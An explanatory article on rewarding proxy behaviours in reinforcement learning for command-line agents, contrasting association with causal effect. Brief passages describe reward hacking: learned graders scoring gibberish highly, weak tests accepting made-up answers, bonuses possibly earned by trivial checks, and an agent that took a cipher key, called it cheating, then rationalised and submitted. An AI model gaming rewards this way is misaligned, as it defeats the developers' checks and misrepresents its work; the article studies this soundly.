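# Rewarding behaviours that predict success without causing it in reinforcement learning

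## How agents are trained and what it means for a behaviour to predict success

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers sometimes add a reward for a habit that good attempts tend to share, such as checking the work before finishing. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, which studies agents that work at a computer's command line. Checking had been one of the two best single predictors of success, but when the researchers rewarded it, the agents checked more and succeeded no more often. Much of the training evidence on such rewards comes from models with about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

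### Runs and outcome rewards

An agent here is a large language model that acts through tools. It writes a command, reads the output, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or hits a limit. A run is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the final answer or stop; many papers call it a "trajectory" or "rollout". Success is the outcome that matters, such as passing every test attached to a programming task. An outcome reward depends only on success and is usually 1 or 0.

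Developers first train most agents with some imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example runs and train the model to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reinforcement learning then works on whatever the model already does at least occasionally, since it can only score actions the model tries.

Outcome rewards can greatly improve a model's performance with little other guidance. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model also began to verify its work, reflect on it and try alternative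 approaches, none of which was directly rewarded. Because the same training changed much else about the model, the joint rise in verification and accuracy doesn't establish how much one contributed to the other, though it is understandable that developers conclude from such results that verification contributes to success.

An outcome reward has a weakness: it arrives only once, at the end of a run, and applies to every action in it. That may be tolerable for a mathematics problem, but agents' runs can get very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one model output plus the computer's response. It cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of good later actions receive the same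 penalty as the mistake. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described reinforcement learning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may try several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and training then makes every step of the run more likely, including the mistaken ones.

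### Rewards for what happens along the way

The obvious remedy is to give feedback earlier. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) used the term "process supervision" for rewarding each correct step of reasoning and "outcome supervision" for rewarding only the correct final answer. Since people cannot grade millions of steps by hand, developers usually train a second model, a process reward model, to do the grading. Newer work on agents has the same aim. For example, *TRCA* (2026) scores each transition in a run because a single shared outcome reward cannot separate helpful steps from harmful ones.

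Grading steps is harder than grading a final answer, because a half-finished solution has no key to check it against. Learned graders also score some bad solutions highly, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding those solutions. Karpathy recalled a grader that suddenly began awarding perfect marks to solutions that started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. When training directly optimised a process reward model's combined scores, those scores rose while correctness stayed flat.

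Developers can use fewer resources by rewarding a habit that a simple rule can detect instead of judging whether each step was correct. A habit that developers reward because they think it leads to success is a proxy behaviour, and the extra reward or penalty attached to it is a behaviour bonus. An occurrence reward is a bonus given whenever the behaviour appears, regardless of whether the agent did it well or whether it helped. Gibberish can't earn reward from such a rule the way it can from a learned grader, but an agent can still earn the reward by looking at a file and ignoring what it sees.

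Some behaviour bonuses serve purposes other than improving success. Guo and colleagues later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because their model tended to mix English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. The bonus slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people found the result easier to read. A bonus for a proxy behaviour, by contrast, is useful only if it improves success.

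### Group-relative policy optimisation, step by step

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the training method behind many of the experiments in this area. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. For each task the model makes a group of $G$ separate runs. Guo and colleagues used 16 per question, Yao and colleagues used 8. Each run $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the method turns the rewards into advantages:

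$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage is a number that determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of an action. Here it is calculated by comparing each run with the other runs at the same task. Suppose two runs out of eight succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful run has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed run about −0.58. Training applies a run's advantage to every token in that run, raising the probability of all the tokens in the two successes and lowering it for all the tokens in the six failures, with a limit on how far a single update can move the model.

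The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making advantages larger when nearly all the runs have the same outcome. If only one run in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with exactly +1 for each success when four of the eight succeed.

If the runs in a group all succeed or all fail, their advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the reward. Agrawal and colleagues give the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a group of $G$ runs that each succeed with probability $p$. With a 5% success rate and eight runs per group, this happens in about two groups in three. The problem is common in practice. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters earned no reward on 41.7% of the problems in one standard mathematics collection and 79.2% of those in a harder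 one.

Outcome-only GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit, and on hard tasks it often provides no training signal. But the wrong alleys Karpathy complains about are a source of noise, and noise averages out. A model chooses its actions partly at random, so from the same point in the same task it will sometimes check and sometimes not. If checking at that point makes no difference, runs that check will succeed as often as runs that don't, and over many runs the updates for and against checking will cancel out. With enough data, an outcome reward therefore reinforces an action according to what it contributes to success. This may take an enormous amount of data when each run has 64 turns and yields a single 1 or 0, which is why developers want denser rewards.

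A behaviour bonus does not cancel in this way, and its effect depends on where it enters the calculation. Guo and colleagues added their language bonus to the reward itself, before the subtraction and division. With a bonus added at that point, if eight runs all fail and four of them earn 0.1 for checking, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Four successes and four failures would produce the same advantages without a bonus. So whenever all the runs have the same outcome, as they usually do on hard tasks, a bonus a tenth the size of the reward for success affects training as strongly as success itself.

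The other place is after the division. Yao and colleagues add a term $s_{i,t}$ to the finished advantage:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = A_i + s_{i,t}$$

The index $t$ marks a position within the run, and the term is zero except on the tokens of turns that show the behaviour. In their penalty for repetitive turns, it was −0.05 per token, which is small compared with advantages of around 1. This version puts the signal on the right turn and avoids the inflation. But it still pushes steadily in one direction, and if the behaviour contributes nothing to success, the outcome part of the advantage does not steadily push back. We should therefore expect training to produce more of the behaviour unless it does some harm.

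The method has a variant for process rewards, described in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). Each step receives a normalised reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow, so an early token can get credit for good steps later on.

### Association, effect and AUC

The association between a behaviour and success is the difference in success rate between runs that show the behaviour and runs that do not. The effect of the behaviour is the change in success rate from making it happen while leaving everything before it unchanged. People often confuse the two. Workplace wellness programmes are a good everyday example, because their effect has been tested in an experiment.

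Employees who join wellness programmes tend to have lower medical bills than those who don't. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) set up a programme at the University of Illinois, recruited 4,834 employees, and randomly chose 3,300 who could take part. They paid people to participate, with between $50 and $650 for completing the full two years. In the year before the programme began, those who went on to take part spent $1,384 less on medical care than those who declined, so the programme cannot have caused that gap. To measure the programme's effect, the researchers compared everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, since random selection had made the two groups alike. The programme led more employees to have a health screening, but after more than two years it had no significant effect on medical spending, other health behaviours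 or productivity.

The researchers then repeated the naive comparison of participants with non-participants on their own data. The result agreed with the earlier observational studies, but the randomised estimate ruled it out. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health and employment-related outcomes*, which covers this trial and a second one, explains that workers who volunteer for such programmes tend to have better health whether or not they take part.

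Checking could predict an agent's success without causing it. An agent whose program already works has turns left to inspect it, while an agent stuck on an error until its turns run out never gets to check. Both cases would strengthen the association between checking and success even if no check ever caught a mistake. If checking doesn't cause success, rewarding it would be an example of causal Goodhart, a form of Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it).

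Papers often report the strength of a predictor as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a score ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the score is only a yes or no, such as whether the agent checked, ties count as half and the formula becomes simple:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of successes that check} - \text{share of failures that check}\right)$$

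Yao and colleagues measured 0.632 for checking before finishing. By this formula, checking was about 26 percentage points more common in successful runs than in failed ones. The association between checking and success also depends on how often runs succeed overall. If a fifth of runs succeed, and checking appears in 50% of the successes and 24% of the failures, then about 34% of runs with a check succeed, compared with 14% of those without. The association is then 20 points. A gap of that size is useful for predicting which runs went well, but it would be the same whether checks make runs succeed or runs that are already going well happen to include them.

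### Watching, intervening and training

A researcher who only observes runs learns how a behaviour is associated with success, and that association can mislead in either direction about whether the behaviour helps. If a model checks its work mainly when a run is going badly, checking could be associated with failure even if every check helps, much as people who have just seen a doctor are sicker than average.

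To measure how checking affects success, researchers have to intervene. They can instruct the model to check, insert a check into the run, or remove one, all without training the model. The cleanest method is to save the state of the agent and its computer at some point, continue from there several times with the check and several times without it, and compare the success rates. Zhang cautions that pasting the earlier text back into the model doesn't restore that state, because files and running programs may have changed in ways the text didn't record. Even a clean comparison gives only the effect of one kind of check, at one kind of moment, for the current model.

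Training with a bonus is a different test from inserting a behaviour into a run, because training changes the model. The agent may learn to check when there is nothing to find, or lose some other useful habit. It may also settle on the easiest action that earns the bonus. A researcher might well find that inserting a careful test of the program into a run raises success, but that training with a bonus does not, because the bonus gives the same reward for listing the files in a folder.

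## An experiment that rewarded verification and left success unchanged

Yao and colleagues, at Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University, tested the checking bonus as part of a larger study of what reinforcement learning teaches a command-line agent. They wanted to know why agents that train on synthetic tasks also get better at harder, more realistic ones. They hypothesised that a model already has most of its skills, such as searching files or installing a package, before reinforcement learning begins, and that the training mainly changes the habits that determine when it uses them. If so, rewarding good habits directly should be an efficient way to train an agent. They tried this with two habits that predicted success about equally well, and rewarding only one of them helped.

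### The agent and its tasks

The behaviour experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 78,000 example runs, which raised its average score on their test tasks from 5.7% to 12.5%.

For reinforcement learning, Yao and colleagues took tasks from a collection that Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, had generated with the help of another AI model. Each task consists of a small isolated computer system, an instruction, and automatic tests that decide whether a run succeeded. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 inspect the tasks and found flaws in more than 60% of them. The most common flaw was a test so weak that a made-up answer in the right format could pass. They discarded the flawed tasks and those that GPT-5.4 failed to solve in two attempts, and kept about 3,500.

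To check how reliable this inspection was, they had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 tasks without access to GPT-5.4's verdicts. Claude classified as flawed 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed, but also 9 of the 15 that it had passed. Some of the 3,500 training tasks therefore probably still reward wrong answers.

The agent trained for 400 steps with a limit of 16 turns per run. The researchers then tested it on 589 tasks from four benchmarks, in areas such as software engineering, debugging, security and data processing. The overall score was the plain average of the four benchmark scores. Each test run was limited to 64 turns and ten minutes, and a run that hit either limit before the agent declared the task finished counted as a failure. This rule affects how well checking appears to predict success.

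### Twelve behaviours ranked by how well they predict success

Yao and colleagues wrote simple rules, which use no AI model, to detect twelve behaviours in the record of a run. They applied the rules to test runs by a model trained only on outcome rewards, and measured how well each behaviour by itself predicted success.

| Behaviour | What the rule measures | AUC | More common in |
|---|---|---|---|
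| Checking before finishing | Whether any of the last three commands before finishing only reads | 0.632 | Successes |
| Repetition | Share of commands nearly identical to an earlier one | 0.631 | Failures |
| Command variety | Number of different command names divided by number of commands | 0.615 | Successes |
| Use of Python or pasted-in text | Share of commands that call Python or feed in a block of text | 0.604 | Failures |
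| Looking before acting | Share of commands that only read, before the agent changes anything | 0.596 | Successes |
| Number of errors | Commands whose output contains an error | 0.563 | Failures |
| Giving up | Whether the run ends on an error without the agent declaring it finished | 0.549 | Failures |
| Error rate | Share of commands whose output contains an error | 0.535 | Failures |
| Changing approach after an error | Share of errors followed by a substantially different command | 0.531 | Successes |
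| Looking first | Whether the first command only reads | 0.524 | Successes |
| Asking for help | Share of commands that request usage information | 0.510 | Failures |
| Finishing prematurely | Whether the agent finishes right after an error or without having checked | 0.507 | Neither |

None of these is a strong predictor. A statistical model that combined all twelve behaviours reached an AUC of 0.735. The same kind of model scored between 0.48 and 0.56, little better than guessing, when it was given the low-level skills that appeared in a run and the task's category. Yao and colleagues see this difference as support for their hypothesis that habits matter more than skills at this stage. They also found that the twelve behaviours predicted success less well before reinforcement learning, with an AUC of 0.64.

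Several of these measures partly reflect how long a run was. Command variety tends to fall as a run gets longer, because an agent has only so many command names to use. The number of errors also predicts failure better than the error rate does. An agent that gets stuck and keeps going until its turns run out will therefore look bad on many of the measures, whatever caused it to get stuck.

Checking and repetition were nearly equal, at 0.632 and 0.631, so this table gives no reason to choose one over the other as a reward.

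### Turning the predictors into rewards

The researchers then used each of the two behaviours as a behaviour bonus in a separate training experiment. One experiment rewarded the model for checking before finishing, and the other penalised it for repetition. In both, they added the bonus to the advantage after normalisation.

The repetition penalty was aimed at turns from which the agent learned almost nothing, so it applied only if both the command and its output closely matched those of an earlier turn. The match was measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. If the similarity was above 0.8 for both the command and the output, the penalty took 0.05 off the advantage of every token in the turn, with a cap of 0.15 per run. This is narrower than the measure in the table, which compares only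 commands. For example, an agent that reruns a test after each attempted fix repeats its command but incurs no penalty if the output changes substantially.

When a group contains both successes and failures, the penalty changes little. With two successes in eight runs, a repetitive turn in a failed run gets −0.63 instead of −0.58. In a successful run it gets +1.68 instead of +1.73, so training still makes it more likely. If the checking bonus was also 0.05, a check in a failed run would get −0.53, so training would still discourage it, but slightly less than the rest of the run. Over 400 steps, though, small changes in the same direction can add up to a change in behaviour.

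When all eight runs fail, the outcome part of the advantage is zero and only the added term remains. Each repetitive turn gets −0.05 and every other turn gets zero, so the agent can learn only to repeat itself less. With a checking bonus, it can learn only to check more, even though the group contains no evidence that checking helps.

How much this matters depends on whether training keeps such groups. Many developers discard them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how DAPO, a popular variant of the method, replaces any group whose runs all succeed or all fail, since it would contribute nothing to outcome-only training. Ivison and colleagues also discard these groups. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on their full collection, about 40% of groups consisted entirely of failures, even with 32 runs per group. The training settings that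 Yao and colleagues list for their 8-billion-parameter model don't include such a filter, though they may have used one without listing it.

All-failure groups were probably less common in their training because they had removed the hardest tasks. Before reinforcement learning, their fine-tuned model solved 32.3% of a held-out set of similar tasks. If every task had that chance of success, only about 4% of groups of eight would fail completely. Some tasks are much harder than others, so the true figure must be higher.

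### Both habits changed, but only one change helped

Compared with a model trained on outcome rewards alone, the model with the repetition penalty repeated itself less and the one with the checking bonus checked more often, as the researchers intended. But only the repetition penalty noticeably raised the average score across the four benchmarks. Yao and colleagues plot these scores but don't state the size of the penalty's gain in the text. Their full recipe, which includes the penalty, scored 19.4%, against 12.5% before reinforcement learning, so the penalty accounts for part of that 6.9-point increase.

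They interpret the result as showing that verification correlates with performance but "does not directly cause task success", and they left the checking bonus out of the recipe.

Repeating commands could plausibly cause failure, because it uses up turns that the agent could spend trying something else. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, built the software that connects Yao's model to the command line, and they analysed the failures of a related model with 8 billion parameters under the same 64-turn limit. Among the tasks it never solved, the model got stuck repeating commands in 39% and ran out of turns in 26%, with some overlap. After the model's first error, 49% of its commands were distinct in successful runs, compared with 18% in runs that failed by looping.

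An extra check uses a turn, and it helps only if there is a mistake, the check reveals it, and the agent can then fix it. The bonus may have failed at any of these points, so we can't tell from the training result alone whether good checks are useless or the model learned to make poor ones.

### What counted as a check

The rule for detecting a check was very loose. It covered up to three commands immediately before the agent finished, and a run counted as checked if any of them only read something, such as listing the files in a folder. This applied regardless of whether the command was relevant to the task or what the agent did with the output.

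It also didn't account for the order of events. If an agent read a file and then broke it with a final edit, the run would still count as checked. The read-only tools that Yao and colleagues give as examples, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, display or search files and folders, but don't run the agent's program. An agent that ended by running its program on a difficult case could therefore count as unchecked if it didn't also look at a file, though running a program is usually a better test than reading it.

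If the bonus followed the same rule, it was an occurrence reward, and the model may have learned just to add a trivial command before finishing. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Yao and colleagues report how often the model checked but not what its extra checks looked like. Agents already tend to accept weak evidence that they are done, which is a reason to take the explanation seriously. *Terminal-World* (2026) analysed the errors of a 32-billion-parameter agent and found that it often finished too early because it relied on superficial feedback from the computer.

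The extra checks may also have been less useful than the ones the model made without a bonus. Gandhi's software already includes an instruction to verify the solution before declaring the task complete, so the bonus added checks to runs where the agent would have skipped them despite this instruction. In some of those runs, the agent probably had little left to check or couldn't find a way to check it.

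Only good checks fix failing runs, so the outcome reward could teach the agent to tell good checks from empty ones if the tests in the training tasks reliably reject wrong answers. If a test accepts a made-up answer in the right format, an agent that finds and corrects its mistake gets the same reward as one that doesn't. The 9 in 15 disagreement between Claude and GPT-5.4 suggests that such tests could have been fairly common even after filtering.

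### Runs that never finish

Another problem concerns the AUC of 0.632 rather than the training result. A run could count as checked only if the agent declared the task finished. Runs that hit the time or turn limit first were automatically classed as both unchecked and failed. They therefore create an association between checking and success even if checking makes no difference.

An invented example shows how large this can be. Suppose that 40 out of 100 runs never finish. Of the other 60, half contain a check, and 30% succeed with or without one.

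| | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished with a check | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Finished without a check | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Never finished | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| All runs without a check | 70 | 9 | 13% |

Checked runs succeed 30% of the time and unchecked runs 13%. Half of the 18 successes contain a check, compared with 21 (about 26%) of the 82 failures. This gives an AUC of 0.62, almost the same as the real one, even though checking has no effect.

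More generally, suppose a share $c$ of finished runs contain a check, a share $u$ of failed runs never finished, and checking makes no difference among the runs that did finish. Then successes contain a check with probability $c$ and failures with probability $c(1-u)$, so

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,c\,u$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 40/82, or about 0.49.

This problem is an inference from the paper's definitions. Yao and colleagues don't discuss it or report what share of runs never finished. Unfinished runs are common in other studies. Gandhi and colleagues saw their model run out of turns on 26% of unsolved tasks, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which uses much longer tasks, found that 79% of unresolved runs ended in a timeout.

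We can also estimate the share from the table of twelve behaviours. The "giving up" measure identifies runs that ended on an error without the agent finishing. None of these can be successes, so an AUC of 0.549 means they made up about 10% of failures. That is a minimum, since an agent can also run out of time or turns just after a command that worked.

Comparing two other rows gives a higher estimate of the share of failed runs that never finished. Every successful run finished, either with a check or without one, while a failed run could do either or never finish. Checking was about 26 percentage points less common in failures than in successes, and premature finishing, which includes all runs that finished without a check, was about equally common in both. So about 26% of failures never finished, assuming both rules define a check the same way. This estimate is rough because premature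 finishing also includes some runs that checked but finished right after an error. If those runs were more common among failures, as seems likely, then more than 26% of failures never finished.

If the share was 26%, unfinished runs alone would produce an AUC of about 0.57 when half of finished runs contain a check, and about 0.62 when nine in ten do, so they could explain between half and nearly all of the association.

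The premature-finishing row also suggests that they may not explain everything. In the invented example, finishing without a check predicts success exactly as well as finishing with one, because the run finished either way. In the real data, finishing without a check predicted neither success nor failure. Agents that finished without checking may have done worse than agents that finished after a check. Or the advantage of finishing could have been cancelled out because the measure also counts finishing right after an error, which is probably a bad sign. Even if the finished runs without a check did do worse, that wouldn't prove that checks help, since agents may be more inclined to check when their program already works.

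Unfinished runs can make checking look more useful than it is. Recalculating the AUC using only finished runs would remove this distortion and need no further training. An agent that repeats itself until it has no turns left fails because of the repetition, so unfinished runs may also help explain why discouraging repetition works.

### Finding a mistake and failing to fix it

Careful checking doesn't help an agent that can't act on what it finds, as several examples from command-line agents show. *T1* (2026) compares an agent before and after reinforcement learning on a task that required downloading old software from a server that no longer had it. The earlier version correctly identified the problem and named the remedy in its closing report, but it had spent half its turns retrying the dead server. After reinforcement learning, the agent made the same diagnosis, switched to another server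 and completed the task. The two versions had different limits on length and turns, but the later version finished within the earlier one's limits. *Terminal-World* reports a similar failure in which the agent recognised that its terminal was stuck, tried to interrupt it, and kept trying after this didn't work.

Sometimes the agent finds a fault that it could perhaps fix and submits the work anyway. Ivison and colleagues describe a run in which their 9-billion-parameter agent had to break a cipher. It took the key directly from the program's internal data, then noted in its reasoning that this was cheating and needed fixing. It then argued that the instructions didn't forbid reading the key and submitted the solution, which scored zero.

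If this is common, rewarding the model for checking trains the wrong part of the process. The model would need to get better at responding when a check finds a problem, which a bonus for checking does not reward.

The problem may shrink as models improve, because a model that solves far more tasks can presumably also repair more of the mistakes it finds. Yao's final agent solved only 9.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the four benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues measured 43.6% for Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model, before they trained it. Yao and colleagues also trained newer models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, but they used those experiments to test their filtered tasks and not the checking bonus, so the finding about checking comes from Qwen3-8B alone.

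### The size of the bonus and the noise in the scores

The researchers chose 0.05 for the repetition penalty after a brief search. They don't state the size of the checking bonus or mention a search for it. The bonus was large enough to make the model check more, but it may not have been the right size. A large bonus could have made the model check in runs where it needed the turn for something else, especially with only 16 turns in training. A smaller one might have left it freer to check when it had reason to. Without results for several sizes, we can't tell whether the comparison with the repetition penalty was fair.

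Small improvements are also hard to detect with so few runs. Yao and colleagues report averages over three seeds (a seed is the number that sets a run's random choices), and their final agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If two versions both vary by this much, the difference between their three-seed averages has a standard error of about 1 point. A real difference would have to be roughly 2 to 3 points to be distinguishable from chance. Even this threshold is uncertain, because a standard deviation calculated from three runs is a coarse estimate, as *EvoWeb* (2026) notes about its own results.

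Larger samples confirm that such agents' scores vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. This warning applies to both the gain from the repetition penalty and the lack of a gain from checking.

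Those figures cover only the variation from testing the same model repeatedly. Retraining the model from scratch would add more, and Yao and colleagues don't say whether their three seeds were separate training runs or repeated tests of one trained model. This could matter a great deal because Ivison and colleagues found that training on these kinds of tasks was often unstable. Performance frequently collapsed after 300 steps, and random faults in the computing infrastructure could determine whether it collapsed.

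The experiment could have missed a small effect of checking on success. Suppose that runs with a check succeed roughly 20 percentage points more often than runs without one, which is plausible for an AUC of 0.632, and that the bonus caused an extra 30% of runs to include a check. If checking caused that whole difference, and the new checks were as good as the old ones, success would rise by 6 points, which the researchers would very likely have noticed. If checking raised a run's chance of success by only 5 points, the overall gain would be 1.5 points, which they would probably have missed with three seeds.

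## Observational studies of which behaviours accompany correct answers

Yao and colleagues found their predictors in the records of a single 8-billion-parameter agent. Other researchers have looked for predictors in the text that reasoning models write as they work through a problem before answering. Mathematics and multiple-choice questions come with answer keys, so researchers can label the behaviours in each run and compare success rates with and without each behaviour.

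In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined which behaviours accompany correct answers in 15,282 runs by 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight of the models handle only text and seven also take images. They found that training a model to reason at length mostly increased behaviours other than those that accompany correct answers.

### What reasoning training increases

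Eight of the 15 were "thinking" models, which developers had trained to produce long working. The other seven were comparison models, mostly "instruct" versions that answer more directly. The models attempted six benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, visual puzzles and specialist knowledge. GPT-4o then read each run and marked nine behaviours as present or absent. For each behaviour $b$, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

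$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

This is another name for the association between the behaviour and success. The table gives the association in percentage points for all 8,282 runs by the text-only models. It also shows how often each behaviour appeared on problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark.

| Behaviour | What the judge looked for | Thinking models | Comparison models | Lift |
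|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | Uses the right facts or framework | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 |
| Confidence calibration | Certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |
| Self-awareness | Recognises missing information | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 |
| Goal tracking | Keeps track of progress towards the goal | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 |
| Evidence citation | Bases claims on the question | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 |
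| Planning | Breaks the problem into steps | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 |
| Self-correction | Revises an earlier step or claim | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | Considers alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Expressed uncertainty | Voices doubt or confusion | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |

Self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressed uncertainty have the three lowest lifts, and they are the three behaviours that were several times more common in the thinking models than in the comparison models. Across all six benchmarks, self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of the thinking models' runs and 3% to 15% of the comparison models' runs. Hypothesis testing appeared in 22% to 52% of the thinking models' runs and 4% to 18% of the comparison models', and expressed uncertainty appeared in 25% to 85% and 4% to 28%, respectively.

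Much larger models showed a similar ranking. When seven frontier models answered 198 difficult science questions, the lift was +14.1 for self-correction, −2.5 for hypothesis testing, −23.2 for expressed uncertainty and +77.9 for confidence calibration. These figures cover only the responses users can see, not any hidden reasoning.

The thinking models were more accurate on four of the six benchmarks, and outcome rewards reinforce an action according to its effect, which lift doesn't measure. These results therefore don't show that reasoning training teaches useless habits. Reinforcement learning also may not have caused the increase in these behaviours. Nyandwi and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo-3-7B that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not the later stages of training, and self-correction already appeared in 34.5% of the thinking version's runs, compared with 1.0% of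 the instruct version's.

### Holding the question fixed

A lift calculated over a whole benchmark compares runs on different problems as well as runs on the same one. To separate the two comparisons, the researchers had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, attempt 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each. For each problem, they subtracted the success rate of the runs without a behaviour from that of the runs with it, then averaged the differences.

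Self-correction was a weak predictor of correct answers in the instruct version of the model, with a difference of +0.08, or 8 percentage points. In the thinking version, its difference was +0.27, making it nearly as strong a predictor as confidence calibration, at +0.31. The thinking version's differences for hypothesis testing and expressed uncertainty were +0.05 and +0.01.

Differences in difficulty can produce a change like this. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy problem and 100 at a hard one, and that runs with self-correction succeed 20 points more often on both:

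| | Runs with self-correction | Success rate | Runs without | Success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 30 | 90% | 70 | 70% | +20 |
| Hard problem | 60 | 50% | 40 | 30% | +20 |
| Both together | 90 | 63% | 110 | 55% | +8 |

Two-thirds of the runs with self-correction come from the hard problem, compared with about a third of the runs without it, which lowers the average success rate of the self-correcting runs. If the problems differed more in difficulty, the pooled association could even be negative. Difficulty is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the behaviour and success.

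Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found the same pattern in people by reanalysing about 4,000 human attempts at visual puzzles. On a given puzzle, successful attempts took longer than failed ones. But people also solved easier puzzles faster and more often, so the two tendencies nearly cancelled out when the puzzles were pooled, and time spent looked almost unrelated to success.

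Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole increase from 12.4 to 27 points. The lower figure covers eight models and three benchmarks, and the thinking models alone had a pooled lift of +16.5. The higher figure comes from a single small model doing mathematics. It is also based on only 132 of the 250 problems, because a problem contributes nothing if the model corrected itself in all eight runs or in none.

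### Counting reflection words

An easier way to measure reflection is to count words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, did this for two reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The counts were higher on harder benchmarks. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), wrong answers contained more of these words than right ones, and accuracy fell as the count rose.

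Yu and colleagues conclude that too much reflection leads models into unproductive searches. That may be true, but the AIME comparison pools problems of varying difficulty, and hard problems could cause both the reflection and the wrong answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise found that models generate more hypotheses as problems get harder.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, suspected that question difficulty explained a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Its wrong answers averaged about 8,200 characters and its right ones about 5,000. They also compared responses to the same question. For each question where at least one of eight earlier responses contained reflection, they sampled 100 responses and split them by whether they contained reflection. On nearly half of these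 questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without, which is roughly what we would expect if reflection were unrelated to accuracy.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, also compared runs on the same question, using 16 runs per question from each of ten models. They measured the share of each run's text devoted to checking, restating or revisiting earlier work. In most models, a higher share was associated with lower accuracy, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics it was associated with higher accuracy.

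This result and the 27-point advantage for self-correction can both hold because the two studies measured different things. Nyandwi and colleagues recorded whether a model revised an earlier claim, while Feng and colleagues measured the amount of review, including repeated checks that changed nothing. A model that fixes a mistake and moves on has corrected itself with very little review.

Whether models reflect more on harder problems depends on how reflection is defined. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted as reflection only what a model writes after its first answer. By this measure, the eight models they studied reflected more on easier problems. Pooling easy and hard problems would then bias a comparison in favour of reflection, whereas it biases the comparison against reflection when researchers count reflection words.

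Word counts also pick up text that isn't reflection. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that was trying one value after another and wrote that it would increase the number "and check again". They left "wait" off their list because it caused too many false positives.

### Mistakes that lead to corrections

Even among runs on the same question, self-correction can look less useful than it is, because a model mostly corrects itself in runs where it has made a mistake. This is reverse causation, since the mistake leads to the self-correction.

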